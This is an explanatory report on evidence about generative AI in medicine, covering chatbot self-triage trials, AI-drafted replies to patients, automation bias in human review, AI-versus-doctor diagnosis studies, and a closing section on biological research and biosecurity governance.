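People who ask a chatbot for advice don't necessarily make better decisions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 British adults. Each participant imagined having the symptoms described in up to two of ten invented cases, then named the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

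The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the chatbots. In the table, the figures for people using their own sources come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

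| | Chatbot alone | People using a chatbot | People using their own sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | At most 34.5% | 47% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | At most 44.2% | About 43% |

People with a chatbot were worse than people without one at naming a relevant condition, and no better at choosing where to go for help.

The transcripts show why the chatbots' knowledge often failed to reach participants. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important symptoms. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions, of which only about a third were correct, and people were poor at picking the right one. The advice was also sometimes inconsistent. When two people described a brain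 haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. The older models could already name the condition 95% of the time when given the full case, so a lack of medical knowledge was not the main reason participants failed to name it. Those models were much weaker at judging urgency, so newer ones have more room to help there. The participants were also healthy people paid to imagine an illness, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might panic.

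A German trial tested ChatGPT's advice without having participants talk to the chatbot. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, gave 600 people symptom descriptions written by real patients. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, read advice on the case from either ChatGPT or a symptom-checker app called Ada, and chose again. ChatGPT's advice made no difference: 54.8% chose correctly before reading it and 54.2% after. With Ada, the share rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. The researchers had entered the full description, so missing information can't explain ChatGPT's result. This trial also used a 2024 version of ChatGPT, but Ada's result shows that software can improve such decisions.

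ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, also misjudged urgency. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes what it calls the product's first independent safety evaluation. The researchers wrote 60 cases, varied the circumstances to get 960 responses, and compared these with three doctors' judgments. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the chatbot rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent. It advised some patients with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to get checked within 24 to 48 hours, whereas in Sheridan's case a chatbot had disagreed with a doctor's advice to wait.

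This study tested the chatbot's answers and did not involve patients making decisions. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told OPB that the chatbot handled textbook emergencies correctly (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). OpenAI told Pulse, a British publication for doctors, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product. That objection is reasonable because the test used written cases, but Bean and colleagues found that real users did worse than chatbots working alone, so more realistic use might not improve the results.

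Chatbots may do better if they interview people, as doctors do. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five chatbots. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The four interviewing chatbots' lists were about 28% more accurate on average, judged against diagnoses that participants had received from a health care provider. Interviewing addresses the missing information that Bean and colleagues found, but not people's difficulty choosing between the suggestions. The study measured the accuracy of the chatbots' lists, not what people did with them, and had no group without AI.

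The evidence is more encouraging for using chatbots to prepare for an appointment. Tan and colleagues analysed conversations with 802 US adults, some of whom used a chatbot that took them through a fixed series of steps while others used a plain one built on the same model. Afterwards, 74% of those who used the structured chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57% of those who used the plain one. However, the trial had no group that prepared without AI, and participants' own ratings did not significantly correlate with those of the doctors who reviewed the conversations, so patients may feel well prepared when they are not.

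*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Rittner and Wulczyn, 2026) tested Google's AMIE chatbot by having it interview real patients before urgent care appointments. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. The study had no comparison group, and every patient had an appointment with a clinician to discuss the suggestions, which many of the people Sheridan described don't have.

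The trials provide little evidence about those people. Tan and colleagues recruited English speakers who used a health app on an Android phone, and Bean and colleagues' participants live in a country with a public health service. Low health literacy is another obstacle. According to figures cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 36% of US adults have only basic or below-basic skills in understanding health information. To test Sheridan's argument, a trial would need to recruit people with real symptoms who live far from a clinic or lack insurance, give a chatbot to some of them, and record who got the right care in time.

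## Generative AI in clinical work and biological research

Patients who write to their own doctor may also get a reply that AI helped to write. Michael Pfeffer described Stanford's tool for drafting these replies in 2024. It is one of the best documented tools in the series, because Stanford published a study of it and several other hospitals have since tested similar ones.

### Drafting replies to patients

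*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool drafted replies for clinicians. Messages went first to Epic, the health record company, where GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted them into general questions, test results, medications and paperwork. GPT-4 then drafted a reply using instructions written for that category, the message, a few facts such as the patient's age and allergies, and the notes from the last visit. The clinician saw the draft and could start from it or from a blank reply.

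The team followed 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology for five weeks in the summer of 2023 and compared the results with the five weeks before. On average, clinicians started from 20% of the drafts available to them, but this varied widely by profession. The rate was 44% for primary care pharmacists and 15% for primary care doctors and advanced practitioners. Reading a message and sending the reply took about 260 seconds on average before the pilot and 268 seconds during it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

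Clinicians did report a lower task load, which fell on average from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and less work exhaustion, which fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 4. However, only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and there was no control group. Clinicians also used an average of only 8.6 drafts each over the five weeks. Fewer than two drafts a week seems too few to cut task load by almost a quarter, so some of the improvement probably had other causes.

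Later studies mostly agree that the drafts save little or no time:

- At the University of California, San Diego, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* covered 122 physicians. They spent longer reading messages, took just as long to reply and sent longer replies.
- In New York, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals used 19.4% of drafts. The system wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply, so staff had more to read. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per reply, before counting this extra work.
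- In a hospital outside the English-speaking world, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found much higher use, at 58%. Clinicians wrote faster when they kept most of a draft, but they lost the time again in reading.

Researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors and concluded that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing a reply (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). Newer models should need less editing, but someone still has to read both the message and the draft.

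### Wachter's case against relying on human review

In Stanford Medicine's *Ask AI*, Pfeffer presented the Stanford study as an early demonstration of how generative AI can help clinicians with a human in the loop. Garcia and colleagues measured use, time and well-being, but not how many errors clinicians missed in the drafts they sent.

Robert Wachter argued at the 2026 symposium that human review is a weak safeguard. According to Stanford University, he said that current AI is right often enough to be useful but not often enough to trust completely, so it is natural to have a person check its output. But people, he said, are very bad at staying vigilant. After a model has been right 25 times in a row, no one looks carefully at the 26th answer, and Wachter called the result "false reassurance."

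Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model makes errors in 100 of every 1,000 drafts. Clinicians, who see mistakes often, catch 80 of them, and the other 20 reach patients. The hospital then buys a better model that makes only 20 errors per 1,000 drafts. Clinicians get used to good drafts and catch just six errors, so 14 reach patients. If the hospital assumed that its staff still caught 80%, it would expect only four.

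Patients are still slightly better off with the new model in this example. Even with no review, they would receive 20 errors, the same number as before. Wachter's argument is therefore a reason not to count on review to catch most of the remaining errors, rather than a reason to avoid better models.

PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the errors adequately. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. The simulation shows that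 review can miss most errors, but it does not show that doctors missed them because they had seen a run of good drafts.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that comes closer to Wachter's scenario. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't separate fading vigilance from a general tendency to defer to a computer.

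Training doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of doctors in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour AI course and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those who got advice with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who got error-free advice.

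Human review can still be very useful. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those notes had too many errors for anyone to safely assume they were right, and doctors who check their own dictation already know what they said. Omissions from a draft are harder to notice. A hospital could test how well its own staff review drafts by planting known errors, as Biro and colleagues did.

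### When AI alone does better than doctors with AI

Relying on human review also means assuming that the reviewer's judgment improves the result. Armitage reported that speakers at the separate 2025 medical education symposium questioned this assumption, the so-called "fundamental theorem" that a human with AI does better than either alone.

Stanford researchers took part in two of the main trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose, with or without GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2025) studied how 92 doctors decided what to do next for a patient. McDuff and colleagues (2025) tested a Google model on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis appeared in a list of ten. The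 figures come from a 2026 commentary in *Nature Medicine*, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*.

| Trial | Task | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Diagnosis, list of ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

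In the first trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone. One explanation is that they had little experience prompting it. *From Tool to Teammate* took this as the starting point for a follow-up trial. The doctors may also have trusted their own first diagnosis over a better suggestion, which would be the opposite mistake to that of Dratsch's radiologists, who accepted bad advice. Simply telling clinicians to be more sceptical could make them reject more good advice. The management trial was more encouraging, because doctors with AI did about as well as the AI alone.

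Newer models have widened the gap between AI and doctors in diagnosis. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) covers a study of actual emergency department cases by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. OpenAI's o1 model gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for doctors.

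In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that makes language models work like a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which describes an earlier version, explains the diagnostic test given to the system and to doctors. Each starts with a short summary of the case and has to ask for everything else, such as the patient's history or a blood test. A second AI model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it.

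MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The doctors were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals normally bring in specialists for the hardest cases.

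Diagnosis in a simulation is also simpler than in a hospital. The model holding the file gives a clear answer to every question, but real patients forget things, and test results can arrive late or contradict each other. The journal's cases all have a known diagnosis, so they can't show how often the system would order needless scans for people who would have recovered anyway. A simulation also can't show whether patients get better. Diagnostic accuracy doesn't guarantee safety. In NOHARM, a test based on real requests for specialist advice, recommendations from 31 models carried a risk of severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, according to the *Nature Medicine* commentary. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess but has given no start date.

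If MAI-DxO does as well with real patients, it will be hard to justify making a lone generalist the final judge of its diagnoses. The doctor would still need to examine the patient, notice missing facts and discuss treatment. Hospitals would have to decide how to assign these jobs, which Wachter considers the central question.

### Can doctors rely on answers that vary?

In the *Fireside Chat with Nate Gross and Lloyd Minor*, Minor asked how worried clinicians should be that a language model may answer similar questions differently. Gross replied that doctors' answers vary too. A Stanford specialist who has worked for 16 hours and has 30 seconds to talk may answer differently when rested and unhurried.

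This is a fair reply to anyone who compares AI with a perfect doctor, but the two kinds of variation differ in important ways. Colleagues can see that a doctor is exhausted, and hospitals can shorten shifts, but a model gives no such sign. Gross granted that a model might once in a thousand times give a wrong answer with the same confidence as the other 999. A flaw in a popular model can also affect thousands of hospitals at once, while a tired doctor's mistakes affect one ward. For tasks such as calculating a dose, hospitals can avoid the problem by keeping the older algorithms.

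Gross described several safeguards at OpenAI. ChatGPT can cite medical guidelines, published studies or a hospital's own care pathways. More than 250 doctors review the company's models during development, including whether they direct patients to emergency care when they should. OpenAI also trains the models to ask follow-up questions when information is missing, and the Fitbit trial of chatbots that interview users supports this approach. These measures are sensible, but citations help only if clinicians open them, and Wachter's argument suggests that clinicians will open them less often as the answers improve.

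Gross also said that doctors' use of AI had roughly doubled each year for two years. He predicted that within another year or two, people would ask whether it is a problem if a doctor does not use AI at some point to make sure that care meets the standard.

The prediction could come true because using AI had become common, even without proof that patients benefit. The results for o1 and MAI-DxO already make a strong case for using AI as a second opinion in difficult diagnoses. The case for using AI more generally is much weaker, because the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues found no significant benefit from giving doctors access to GPT-4, and AI-drafted messages have saved little time.

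### Time to learn

Clinicians need time to learn what these tools do well and badly. At the 2025 symposium, Kimberly Lomis of the American Medical Association said the health system had evolved in a way that left clinicians no time "to think and learn." She wanted tools that teach doctors while helping them with decisions, and called hospitals' current view of productivity short-sighted. Speakers at the medical education symposium that week cited an estimate that a primary care doctor would need 26.7 hours to do everything expected in a day.

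Speakers at the 2026 medical education symposium distinguished "de-skilling", in which experienced doctors lose skills they no longer practise, from "never-skilling", in which trainees who rely on AI never acquire the skills. A doctor who has never learned to diagnose without AI will have trouble spotting its mistakes, so human review could become even less reliable in the next generation.

### AI in biological research

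Researchers also use generative AI to look for new drugs and to study how diseases work. At the 2024 symposium Fei-Fei Li mentioned models that generate new molecular sequences, which could lead to new antibiotics. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research, the cardiologist Jessica Mega and Sylvia Plevritis, a Stanford professor of biomedical data science, spoke on a panel about research. Mega described "an opportunity to see the unknown."

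Mega's example was hyperspectral imaging, which records features that the human eye can't see. AI could search such images of tissue samples for patterns that indicate disease. Because a pathologist could not confirm these patterns by looking, researchers would have to test them in other ways, for example by following patients to see who becomes ill.

In 2025 Russ Altman, a Stanford bioengineer, named foundation models, which learn from huge datasets and can be adapted to many tasks, as a key advance for biomedical research. ChatGPT runs on a foundation model, but such models can also learn from data on proteins or cells. For example, a model trained on millions of protein sequences learns which building blocks tend to occur together, and researchers can adapt it to suggest a protein with a particular function. Researchers still have to test in the laboratory whether the suggested protein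 has that function. Altman said better models were helping with protein and molecule design, the analysis of clinical images and the study of how cells work.

James Zou presented a "virtual biotech company" at the separate life sciences symposium in 2026 that applies AI agents to a later stage of drug development. About 37,000 agents read clinical trial results and found genetic features associated with a 48% higher likelihood of a drug reaching the market. If 10 in 100 drugs normally reach the market, about 15 in 100 would with these features. The features could help a company choose which drugs to pursue, but a correlation in past trials may not hold for new ones.

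### Misuse and biosecurity

A model that helps design medicines might also help someone cause harm. Biologists call such technology dual use. The 2025 symposium ended with a half-hour session on AI-driven threats to health. Stanford Medicine's *2025 RAISE Health Symposium* (2025) lists the session's subjects as biological threats and the misuse of personal health data, but names no speakers. Armitage's report mentions misuse in its opening lines, but none of its sixteen highlights comes from the session.

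David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, discussed dual use at the 2026 symposium. According to an AI-generated summary on the website pulse.bot, Relman argued that the 1975 Asilomar meeting is a poor model for governing AI and called for layered governance. Such summaries can easily distort a talk, so this is at best an outline of Relman's position.

At Asilomar, California, in 1975, scientists agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms, then a new technique. There are good reasons to doubt that the same approach would work for AI. Fairly few laboratories could do the DNA experiments at the time, and many depended on public funding, so a small group could agree on rules that most of the field would follow. The leading AI models are now developed by private companies that compete to release them. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't take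 back the copies.

Layered governance means several separate safeguards, so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose an AI developer's safeguards block 90% of dangerous requests, and companies that make DNA to order detect 90% of the dangerous orders that follow. Only 1% would get past both, unless the same trick worked on both.

Some of these layers are currently weak. MedBound Times reports that US companies' screening of DNA orders is still mostly voluntary, although a bipartisan bill introduced in 2026 would make it mandatory. Rules for biological research do not cover experiments that AI systems run automatically, and rules for AI do not specifically address biology.

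Experts disagree about how much AI has increased the danger so far. The National Academy of Medicine's *Preparing for a Future of AI-Enabled Biology* (2026), the agenda for an August 2026 workshop, notes significant uncertainty about which risks are new, which are plausible in practice and which may be overstated.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI assistance made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, since laboratory work takes practical skill that written advice may not supply. But a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and it provides little evidence about what AI could do for a trained biologist.

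Current models are also much more capable. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic treated that model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, which concerns help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.
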